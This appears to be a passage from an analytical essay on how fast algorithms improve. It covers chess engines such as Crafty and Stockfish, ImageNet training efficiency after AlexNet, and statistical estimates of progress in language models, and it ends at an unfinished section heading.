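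For Go, she relied on tests in which each doubling of a program's computation added around 100 points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. The record of overall progress was patchier. In a series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year but did not change during another three-year period. Data on the computers they used is also hard to find.

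Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, credit hardware with far more of the progress in chess. They fitted the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of computing power. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling, and compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They attributed the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. In Go, a tenfold increase was associated with a similar gain of 246 points, but compute accounted for only 49% of the variation.

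The 88% is not a reliable estimate of hardware's share. Compute is the only explanatory variable in the regression, but the programs of 2019 benefited from sixty years of software improvements as well as faster machines, so the estimate includes the effects of anything that improved alongside compute. Thompson and colleagues point to experiments showing that more compute causes better performance in these fields, but they don't establish that compute caused 88% of the improvement.

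### Old engines on new hardware, and the reverse

A swap experiment avoids most of these problems by running engines from different years on the same hardware. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, did this in 2010 and reported the results on a forum as bob, in *Final results*. He tested the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same machine, with the same opponents and time controls, in runs of 30,000 games. The 2010 version was 360 points stronger.

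To estimate the effect of hardware, Hyatt halved the old version's thinking time, which lowered its rating by 76 points, then halved it again, which lowered it by another 88. The best desktop processor of 2010 ran Crafty about 1,000 times as fast as a 1995 Pentium, after an allowance for the inefficiency of using six cores. That is about ten doublings, or 800 points at 80 points per doubling. Hyatt did not particularly trust the hardware total or the software total, but was fairly confident that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software.

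Crafty's gain of 360 points equals 4.5 doublings over 15 years, or one every 40 months, which is almost the same rate as for SAT competitions and for integer programming since 2001. But Crafty is only one program. It could compete with any engine in the mid-1990s, but by 2010 it was some 200 to 300 points behind the leader. Another forum member therefore argued that the field's software had gained around 600 points, which would shorten the doubling time to two years.

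The measured hardware speed-up also depends on the program. In a related thread, *harware vs software advances*, the programmer Don Dailey reported that the old engine Rebel ran only about 100 times as fast on one core of a 2010 processor as on a 1995 Pentium. Hyatt replied that Rebel was written for old chips and could not use the new ones properly. They also disagreed about extra cores. Dailey counted the work of spreading a search across them as software progress, while Hyatt counted the gain as hardware progress because he had written parallel searches long before 1995.

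Later tests estimated how well a modern engine would have played on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a forum user called hippke, estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop chip. IBM's Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish could search and worked out which year's hardware could have searched that many, without running it on a 1994 computer. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measurements of Stockfish's own speed on old chips and revised the date to 1997. Desktop computers running the engines of their own time reached that level around 2006, so the newer software would have got them there about ten years earlier.

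The 2021 test also showed how much k can vary within a single engine. Hippke played Stockfish 8, searching 17.5 million positions per move in games with 90 seconds for 40 moves, against a copy with half the time, then repeated the comparison at lower and lower speeds. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the twelfth by 335. The first six halvings lowered it by 272 points in total, and the last six by 1,127. A forecaster who took k from the fastest speeds would attribute nearly all of the 50 points a year to software, while one who took it from the slowest speeds would conclude that software had got worse.

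The fall in returns also differs between engines. Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* gives a rule of thumb for the engine Houdini 3 that a doubling is worth about 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the positions searched per move. For the doubling that gave Stockfish 8 its 14 points, the rule predicts about 71 points.

The figure of 14 comes from a match of 100 games, two-thirds of them drawn, which gives a margin of error of roughly 40 points either way. Tests of Stockfish 9 in *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, found that doubling the time added 109 points at 15 seconds for 40 moves and still added 45 at 20 minutes, though the 20-minute match also had only 100 games. Returns fell in both sets of tests, but by different amounts.

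Running an old engine on new hardware is the more direct test, because it gives a ratio of computation without converting from Elo. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and hippke responded with *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is five doublings in eight years, or one every 19 months. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, or three doublings.

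This test gives chess a fixed target after all, namely the strength of Stockfish 13. It covered only games of 30 seconds or less, and hippke assumed that the result would hold for longer ones. Extending the test to older engines proved impractical. The 1990s engine Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish. That result shows that Rebel 6 was weaker but gives no ratio, as when a solver never finishes.

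The rating gap between the same two Stockfish versions depends heavily on their opponents. It was 631 points when Stockfish played only itself, but 379 on a public list with many engines. Hippke's eightfold hardware gain added 189 points, which is 30% of the first gap and 50% of the second. This matters for Grace's calculation too, because the Belle experiments matched an engine against itself. Subtracting a k inflated by self-play from progress on a public list makes software's share look too small. A similar error is possible wherever researchers subtract an estimate of hardware's contribution, including in language models.

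### The neural network of 2020

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts and tuned through large numbers of test games. The developers then added a small neural network that scores a position from basic inputs, and kept the same search method. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network's design came from engines for shogi, or Japanese chess. A typical move changes only a piece or two, so the engine can update part of the network's calculation and reuse the rest, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

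The network gained 92.8 Elo points over the handwritten evaluation in 60,000 games at 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and 89.5 points in 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight processor threads. Stockfish had been gaining about 80 points a year, so this one change was worth roughly a year's progress. By the end of August, the new version led Stockfish 11 by 130 points in a test of nearly 50,000 games, according to a post in *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* (2020). *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* (2020), a Chess.com article, reported that the new version was stronger despite examining positions at half the old speed. But in Chess.com's own 600-game tournament, which also included the neural engine Leela Chess Zero, the old and new versions were quite comparable.

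Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, guessed in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to keep up with Stockfish 12. At 60 points per doubling of computation, 130 points would be equivalent to about 4.5 times as much computation.

The network learned from positions that engines had already scored. The developers trained the first networks on the results of moderately deep searches of millions of positions, so the networks learned to estimate what a search would find without running it. For Stockfish 14, released in 2021, they used billions of positions scored by Leela and billions scored by Stockfish. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

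The gain comes partly from a new algorithm, partly from data and partly from earlier computation. The partly reusable network is a new algorithm in the ordinary sense, and without it the evaluation would be too slow to be useful. But the same network would play terribly if its numbers were random instead of learned from the scored positions, and Stockfish's developers call Leela's data essential. In chess, unlike in language, engines can produce such data from the rules alone, so the data is largely the result of computation that other programs have already done. The test games of August 2020 compared the trained network with the handwritten formula, so they measure the combined effect of the design and the data.

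How much the earlier computation matters depends on how often people use the result. Suppose engines produce the training data by scoring a billion positions, searching 10,000 further positions for each, or 10 trillion in all. A 40-move game at hippke's starting speed involves searching 700 million positions. If the trained network cuts that to a third, the savings match the computation used to produce the data after about 21,000 games, not counting the training itself. An engine with many users therefore saves computation overall, even when all the earlier work is included. But counting only the computation per move overstates the efficiency gain, because part of the work has moved to an earlier stage. This was partly true before 2020 too, since tuning the handwritten formula also took a great many games.

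Chess gains up to mid-2020 fit a reference class of classical algorithms best, because later gains come partly from machine learning. The 32-fold gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 includes some of those later gains. If the neural network contributed a factor of three to four, as Kaufman guessed, the remaining gain is 8- to 11-fold, and the doubling time from 2013 to early 2020 was about two years. Progress was faster in the following period by the developers' estimate that Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. Over about three years, that is a doubling every 14 months or less. Using the later gains to show that machine learning follows an older classical trend would be circular.

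## ImageNet: training to the accuracy of AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, chose ImageNet as their fixed problem. It is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million training images. AlexNet's results on it in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks.

### The protocol

The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right category had to be among the model's top five predictions for 79.1% of test images. Hernandez and Brown took this figure from a modern re-implementation of AlexNet. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, possibly with a more favourable test procedure.

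They trained most of the models themselves, using public re-implementations with the recommended settings and little tuning. For each model, they noted how many epochs, or passes through the training images, it took to match AlexNet's accuracy, and calculated the compute used up to that point.

AlexNet needs 0.77 billion FLOP to classify one image and about twice that to adjust the model afterwards, for a total of about 2.3 billion. Training it for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images therefore takes 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, which Google researchers published in 2019, needs 0.39 billion FLOP to classify an image and matched AlexNet's accuracy in four epochs, so it took 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train, 44 times less than AlexNet.

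The table shows every model that held the record for the least compute. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public tracker set up to continue the series.

| Model | Date | Epochs | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
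| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

EfficientNet's gain came mostly from needing fewer passes over the data (epochs), while ShuffleNet v2 gained slightly more from reducing the computation per pass. GoogLeNet used more computation per pass than AlexNet but needed only eight passes. Neither factor improved steadily. The number of epochs fell from 90 to 8, rose to 24 and then fell to 4. The total gain necessarily rises at every step, because the table includes only record-holders.

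Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute 16 architectures needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and ten of them never held the record for least compute. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 needed more than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 needed a little under half as much as AlexNet. VGG-11 and ResNet-50 both ended up far more accurate than AlexNet, so an architecture can greatly improve accuracy without lowering the record.

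### Which techniques get the credit

Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44× gain to batch normalization, residual connections, sparsity, better scaling and architecture search. Batch normalization keeps the signals between layers in a standard range, and had cut the computation needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14. Residual connections let a signal skip past a layer. Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections in the network.

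"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" credits sparsity with at least 4.3×, which is GoogLeNet's entire gain. That leaves 5.8× of ShuffleNet v2's 25× gain for batch normalization and residual connections. EfficientNet then added 1.8×, which its developers attribute largely to architecture search, an automated search for good designs.

This division is rough. Hernandez and Brown removed individual techniques in only a few experiments, and otherwise relied on indirect evidence such as what each model's designers credited for its gains. They point out that designers have an incentive to emphasise whatever is new. When they tried to train ShuffleNet without batch normalization, the model didn't learn at all, so the contributions of ShuffleNet's architecture and batch normalization can't simply be separated and multiplied.

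Scaling is a different kind of improvement. Tan and Le (2019) explain in *EfficientNet* that designers usually enlarged a network by arbitrarily adding layers, widening them or feeding in larger images. EfficientNet's method adjusts all three together. Hernandez and Brown used it to shrink ResNet-50, which cut the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 2.1. ResNet-50 was larger than that accuracy required, so they could save compute without a new kind of layer.

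The 44× figure counts only the final training run, so it leaves out the computation used in the architecture search. Chess has the same problem, since engines had already used computation to score Stockfish's training positions.

### How much the 44× depends on the details

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained another 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If the original AlexNet had trained for only 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30×. This smaller gain would lengthen the doubling time only to about 17 months.

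The EfficientNet figure is also imprecise because the counts are in whole epochs. A model credited with four could have matched AlexNet at any point during the fourth, so the gain could be anywhere between 44× and 59×. Tan supplied the EfficientNet data and ran an extra experiment for it, cutting the warm-up, in which the adjustments start small and grow, from the normal five epochs to one. The usual warm-up would have lasted longer than the four epochs the model needed.

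The learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, had a larger effect. The standard schedule cut it tenfold every 30 epochs, and many newer models matched AlexNet at 31 epochs, right after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced these steps with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by 2 to 4×, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

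The choice of schedule could change the shape of the trend more than its endpoint. If GoogLeNet was one of the models that took 31 epochs on the stepped schedule, its gain would have been 1.1× instead of 4.3×, and the first two years of progress would almost disappear, but ShuffleNet v2 would still have gained 16×.

Hernandez and Brown think that 44× is, if anything, too low. AlexNet's designers optimized it for the accuracy it reached, whereas later designers aimed higher. The re-implementation of AlexNet probably also starts from better initial values than the original did. The count of operations also leaves out gains from less precise arithmetic, which makes each operation faster.

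Hernandez and Brown also briefly checked a harder target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1 reached it in 71 epochs, with 10× less compute than ResNet-50. They reported a doubling time of 17 months and were surprised that it was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy, since they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target.

The ResNet-50 result can't show that the choice of target makes little difference, because its doubling time depends on which period and gain are used. They also found a 10× gain between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet in the compute needed to run a trained model, and for that gain they gave a period of three and a half years and a doubling time of 13 months. Over the same period, the 10× training gain would also have a doubling time of 13 months. The tracker lists the training gain as 10×, but its compute figures for the two models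 differ by a factor of 23, which would mean a doubling about every nine months over three and a half years.

Measuring cost in dollars would have given a very different result. In the public contest DAWNBench, the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, within a year of the contest's announcement. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of the chips all contributed, but counting operations excludes these gains.

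### Only ImageNet images

For this benchmark, OpenAI's tracker allowed only ImageNet as training data. Entrants couldn't add images or human-written captions, but they could use automated augmentation, which makes altered copies of the existing images. OpenAI's announcement, *AI and efficiency*, gives the same rule in a footnote. The tracker's translation benchmark didn't restrict training data.

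The rule removes one of the main differences between machine learning and integer programming. A developer couldn't reach the target with less compute by finding better photographs, just as a solver can't replace a hard instance with an easier one. EfficientNet's 22× gain from training for fewer epochs came from learning faster from the same images. The rule also means that the measurement excludes any efficiency that developers gain by improving their data.

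OpenAI invited researchers to submit new records, but the tracker's last entry is EfficientNet, from May 2019. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still cites the 44× gain and the 16-month doubling time as evidence that training methods have improved consistently.

### A statistical estimate across all accuracies

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu object to measuring progress at a single threshold. If the threshold is easy, an old model can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If it is hard, the old model may need enormous amounts of compute or never reach it, and algorithms seem to explain all of the progress. Researchers who compare solvers have the same difficulty with problems that the old solver never finishes.

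Erdil and Besiroglu instead used the published results of more than a hundred models of widely varying accuracy. They measured top-1 accuracy P, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. Leaving out random noise, their model is

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × ln(number of training images).

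Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so too little compute or too little data will hold accuracy down. A year of progress raises C by a₁, and a doubling of compute raises it by a₂ × ln 2. Algorithmic progress is therefore worth one doubling of compute every

(a₂ / a₁) × ln 2 years.

The best estimates, 0.159 for a₁ and 0.154 for a₂, give a doubling time of about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to random resamples of the data and reported an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months, or from a tenfold to a 1.4-fold efficiency gain per year. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two estimates don't conflict.

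Nearly all the progress came from saving compute rather than data. Compute-saving improvements explained four to 11 times as much of the rise in accuracy as data-saving ones, whose coefficient, b₁, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hernandez and Brown call EfficientNet's 22× gain from fewer passes data efficiency, but here it counts as saving compute, because D depends on the number of different images, not on how often the model sees them.

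Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit for higher accuracy among algorithms, compute and data by averaging over every order in which the three could have been upgraded. This avoids the arbitrary choice of order that came up with the SAT solvers. Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 42% from AlexNet to the much later and larger ViT-e, and 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Algorithms seem to have mattered more in the early years and compute more later.

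Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how the halving time depends on the threshold.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time of compute |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

They correctly conclude that the estimate can vary by a factor of ten, but most of the variation comes from the last row. They also say that AlexNet's low threshold is one of two main reasons Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, but their own numbers don't support this. They put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at around 63%, and a threshold at that level would give a halving time of about 7.6 months, less than half Hernandez and Brown's figure.

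Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown missed improvements in the software that runs neural networks on GPUs. Faster software cuts training time without changing the number of operations. It could therefore affect Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate only for models whose compute they inferred from training time, one of their two methods.

The choice of models may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations, which make up most of Hernandez and Brown's data, and any model that involved architecture search, which should rule out EfficientNet. They did include models trained on extra images. Their method controls for the number of images but not their quality, and its year term picks up whatever else improved over time. If researchers learned to choose better images, the method would count this as algorithmic progress.

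Some of the progress may also consist of adapting to larger computers. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy updated a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern techniques more than halved its error rate with no extra compute or data, but a miniature Vision Transformer, a much newer design, performed poorly with the same compute. An architecture that performs best at today's scale could therefore have been useless at AlexNet's.

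*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still pools the nine-month estimate with other measurements to set a baseline for the rate of efficiency progress, although the models behind the estimate date from 2022 or earlier. The estimate's wide interval is a good reason to give it less weight than a more precise one. The estimate also assumes a constant rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether the rate was constant.

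### Overfitting to ImageNet

Researchers may have tuned their networks to ImageNet's test images, just as solver developers may have tuned their programs to MIPLIB. If so, newer models would need less training compute to reach 79.1% accuracy on those images, but the efficiency gain would be smaller on other images.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected images in the same categories. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If years of repeated testing had led designers to overfit, the newest models should have lost the most. On an easier version of the new test set, the top twelve models lost only 0.5 to 1.0 points of top-5 accuracy, so the drop seems to come mainly from harder images.

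Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, changed the training data as well. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories unrelated to ImageNet's. The images came from the web and were not labelled by humans, so many labels were wrong. They trained nine architectures on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The architectures ranked exactly as they do on ImageNet, with similar relative gains. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by about half on both datasets, from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on the new one.

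Results on practical tasks are less encouraging. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) covers six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On four of the six, architectures newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no progress. On several datasets, extra training data or task-specific augmentation helped more than a newer architecture.

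These studies suggest that progress on ImageNet was real and carries over to other large, varied image collections, but not to every image task. They compare accuracy, though, and none repeats the compute measurement. A newer architecture could match VGG's accuracy on camera-trap photographs with far less training, and these results would not show it.

### Contests that also fix the architecture

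In the AlgoPerf contests, entrants get a fixed network, dataset, target and computer, and can change only the training algorithm, which includes how to adjust the model and in what order to use the data. Two of the tasks use ImageNet, one with ResNet-50 and one with a Vision Transformer. Entrants can't tune to a single task, because their algorithm or its range of settings must be the same for every task.

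*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) analysed the first contest. The winner of the main category, Distributed Shampoo, trained the Vision Transformer in 43% of the time allowed. The baseline took 91%, so the winner was 2.1 times as fast. Over all eight tasks, it was about 28% faster on average. Only one entry reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, and it used 97% of the time allowed. The baseline and Distributed Shampoo each reached it at least once, but not consistently.

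The next round was stricter, requiring a single group of settings for all nine tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner reached six of the nine targets but missed ResNet-50's. The runner-up was nominally a new method, but its developers' settings made it effectively a well-tuned version of AdamW, a standard training algorithm.

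We can't infer from these contests how fast ImageNet efficiency has improved since 2019, because they measure time instead of operations, and the best general-purpose algorithm need not be the best one for ImageNet. Still, the gains are modest compared with 44×. AlgoPerf doesn't allow changes to the network, so this fits Hernandez and Brown's view that such changes were responsible for most of the 44×.

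### Comparison with the solver record

The AlexNet doubling time of 16 months is near the 13 months of Bixby's chain, but well under the 42 months that Koch and colleagues' direct comparison implies for integer programming between 2001 and 2020. Even the upper end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, 25 months, is shorter. One reason for the faster progress may be growing investment, which Hernandez and Brown think was probably important for sustaining the rate of progress. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. If so, the same rate would be a poor guide to a period when investment stops growing.

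Six record-holders in seven years are too few to establish a smooth trend, although Hernandez and Brown say that most researchers found the gains surprisingly regular. No model set a record in the 31 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet, and then ShuffleNet nearly doubled MobileNet's efficiency in under three months. Gains between solver releases were uneven too, but Bixby averaged over many hundreds of problems, while ImageNet is only one. It is more like a single MIPLIB instance than the whole collection, and gains on single instances ranged from very small to enormous.

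The AlexNet measurement most resembles the classical case in what the researchers held fixed. It uses one accuracy target and one set of images, and it counts operations, which excludes hardware gains. The training runs also got smaller over time, so growing scale can't have produced the improvement. None of the critics' three objections applies to this measurement, which makes it the strongest evidence so far that machine learning can improve as classical algorithms do when the problem is fixed. However, the best models had already far exceeded AlexNet's accuracy by 2019, and a developer at the frontier is usually trying to reach a level that no earlier model has reached with any amount of compute.

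## Translation and language models: estimates from published results

Hernandez and Brown also measured progress in language and games, which they considered the capabilities attracting the most attention and investment in 2020. They found faster gains in these areas than on ImageNet, but each estimate is based on a comparison of just two systems.

| Old system | New system | Task | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
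|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | English–French translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | English–French translation | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2, a team computer game | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

### Translation, Go and Dota

The WMT-14 translation benchmark has a fixed set of test sentences. Its BLEU score measures how closely a system's wording matches human translations. Seq2Seq, a neural network from 2014, scored 34.8, and Google's GNMT reached 39.92 in 2016. The Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, beat both scores in 2017.

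Nobody retrained the old systems for this comparison. Hernandez and Brown took an existing estimate of 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for Seq2Seq and the published total of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the smaller version of the Transformer. The Transformer's developers told them that this version had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. The gain is therefore

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.

The gain would be 81× if the true share were 15% and 48× if it were 25%, but the doubling time would stay close to six months.

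Both translation results end with the Transformer, so they largely measure the same invention from two starting points and can't show whether earlier progress was steady. OpenAI also lists the Seq2Seq entry as an ensemble (several separately trained networks whose predictions are combined), so part of the saving came from needing only one network.

OpenAI limited training data for ImageNet but not for translation, though it considered splitting the translation results into categories later. An entrant could have reached 34.8 with less compute by finding better examples of translated text. Nobody submitted a newer translation record, so this never affected the results, but a longer series would have mixed gains from better algorithms with gains from better data.

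In Go, AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute in total than AlphaGo Zero and matched it after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which gives a gain of about 8×. The Dota comparison is less reliable because the original OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game's makers changed its balance about every two weeks, and the rerun learned only the final version. Hernandez and Brown attribute some of the original run's compute to these changes but could not tell how much. According to OpenAI's announcement, the rerun also came three months after the original, not two, which would lengthen the doubling time from 25 days to about 39.

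Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota rates belong to "a different regime", because they cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group rather than a large scientific community. The Dota rate would give a gain of more than 15,000× if sustained for a year. They add that Go and Dota would need further gains of only 3× and 5× over five years to beat the ImageNet rate.

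There is a longer record for learning through trial and error, the method these game-playing systems use. According to the 2024 preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2021 study by Florian Dorner found that the amount of practice needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. But less practice doesn't necessarily mean less compute, because a system can do more computation per attempt.

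Hernandez and Brown also used the translation result in a more speculative calculation. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by the 25-fold ImageNet gain over the same period and concluded that effective compute, the amount developers would have needed to get the same results with 2012 methods, had grown 7.5 million-fold. They thought 25-fold was probably too low for the largest systems, partly because efficiency had improved faster in translation. But the calculation applies a gain measured on small image classifiers to much larger systems that do other things.

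### A formula fitted to published language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, uses language models of many sizes to estimate the gain from better algorithms. It adapts the statistical method that Erdil and Besiroglu used for ImageNet.

Ho and colleagues collected data on about 400 models from more than 200 papers and tested 25 of them themselves. About 231 of the 400 had a known publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), amount of training data and perplexity on a standard test text. The test texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate the results.

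They started from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, E its floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The last two terms in the equation shrink as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues then added time. They assumed that a model published in year Y performs as if its parameters and data were larger than they really are:

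N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b and doubles every (ln 2)/(a + b) years.

The rates a and b are calculated from the fitted coefficients. For data, the fit estimates an exponent β, which measures how strongly the loss falls with more data, and a coefficient β_year, which measures how strongly it falls with a later date. The rate b is β_year/β. The published estimates are 0.038 for β_year and 0.030 for β, which gives a b of 1.27, so effective data grew about 3.5-fold a year and doubled every 6.6 months. The calculation for parameters is the same, but the yearly coefficient was almost zero.

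These estimates don't establish that all the progress came from better use of data. Neither yearly coefficient alone differs significantly from zero, and when Ho and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, one tended to rise as the other fell. Only the combination was reliably positive, in about 95% of the resamples.

Small errors in β also matter because it is in the denominator. Its 90% interval runs from 0.020 to 0.050. With β_year held at 0.038, the doubling time of effective data would range from 4.4 to 10.9 months across that interval.

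Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version had an R² of 0.91, but several others were almost as good. The results also changed between the preprint of March 2024 and the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

| Version of the paper | Fit | Halving time of compute | Interval |
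|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) |
| Published | preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) |
| Published | several formulas pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months |

The published abstract rounds the pooled result to about eight months and gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, although this appears as a 95% interval in the body of the paper. Compute requirements therefore fell by a factor of about three a year, with a range from 1.5 to 64.

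### The 22,000-fold total

At a halving time of 7.5 months, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, a total gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. They attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the other 5 to 40% to algorithms.

They call the 22,000× a naive extrapolation, because no comparison between models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. This is partly to be expected, since observing such a gain directly would require a model trained with 2014 methods and an enormous amount of compute, and early researchers probably never trained one. Gundlach and colleagues later investigated the total with controlled experiments and traced most of the progress to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, whose advantage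 grows with scale.

Ho and colleagues also looked more directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, these rates would give gains of about 600× and 90×. They preferred the fitted formula because few later models had known training compute and the result depended on which earlier model they chose. Still, this direct comparison is the part of their work closest to the AlexNet measurement, and it gives a similar rate.

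### Other things that changed over time

Ho and colleagues worked from published results and did not retrain any models, whereas solver researchers rerun old releases. They used a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and date, and counted the improvement associated with the date as algorithmic progress. This estimate is a statistical residual, much like software's share of the progress in chess, so it can include other things that improved over the years.

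One published estimate is that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Several changes that have little to do with a better algorithm can have at least as large an effect.

| Change | Fall in perplexity in one example | Equivalent progress at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 32% | 3.7 years |
| Predicting pieces of words instead of whole words | 30% | 3.4 years |
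| Undoing oddities in how WikiText splits up words | 10% | 1 year |

In the first example, the WikiText perplexity of a model with 1.3 billion parameters fell from 8.27 to 5.59 without more training text. Two of the three tests consist of Wikipedia articles, so adding Wikipedia to the training data helps more than it would on most other text.

Ho and colleagues checked whether such changes could explain their result. The halving time was 5.5 months when they controlled for the size of each benchmark's vocabulary. It was 5.7 months when they kept only models trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, which were about 85% of the total. Most of the excluded models had the test text in their training data. Both halving times are close to the main estimate of 6.1 months, so these differences probably didn't create the trend.

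Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction, is harder to dismiss. A rough calculation suggests that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues count longer contexts as an algorithmic improvement, which is reasonable because using them efficiently took new methods. But solver tests have no equivalent, because a new solver receives no more information about the problem than the old one.

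The formula also doesn't separate better data from better use of the same data. Developers introduced new algorithms while scaling up, which makes it hard to tell the effects of the algorithms from the effects of scale.

### Whitfill's objection

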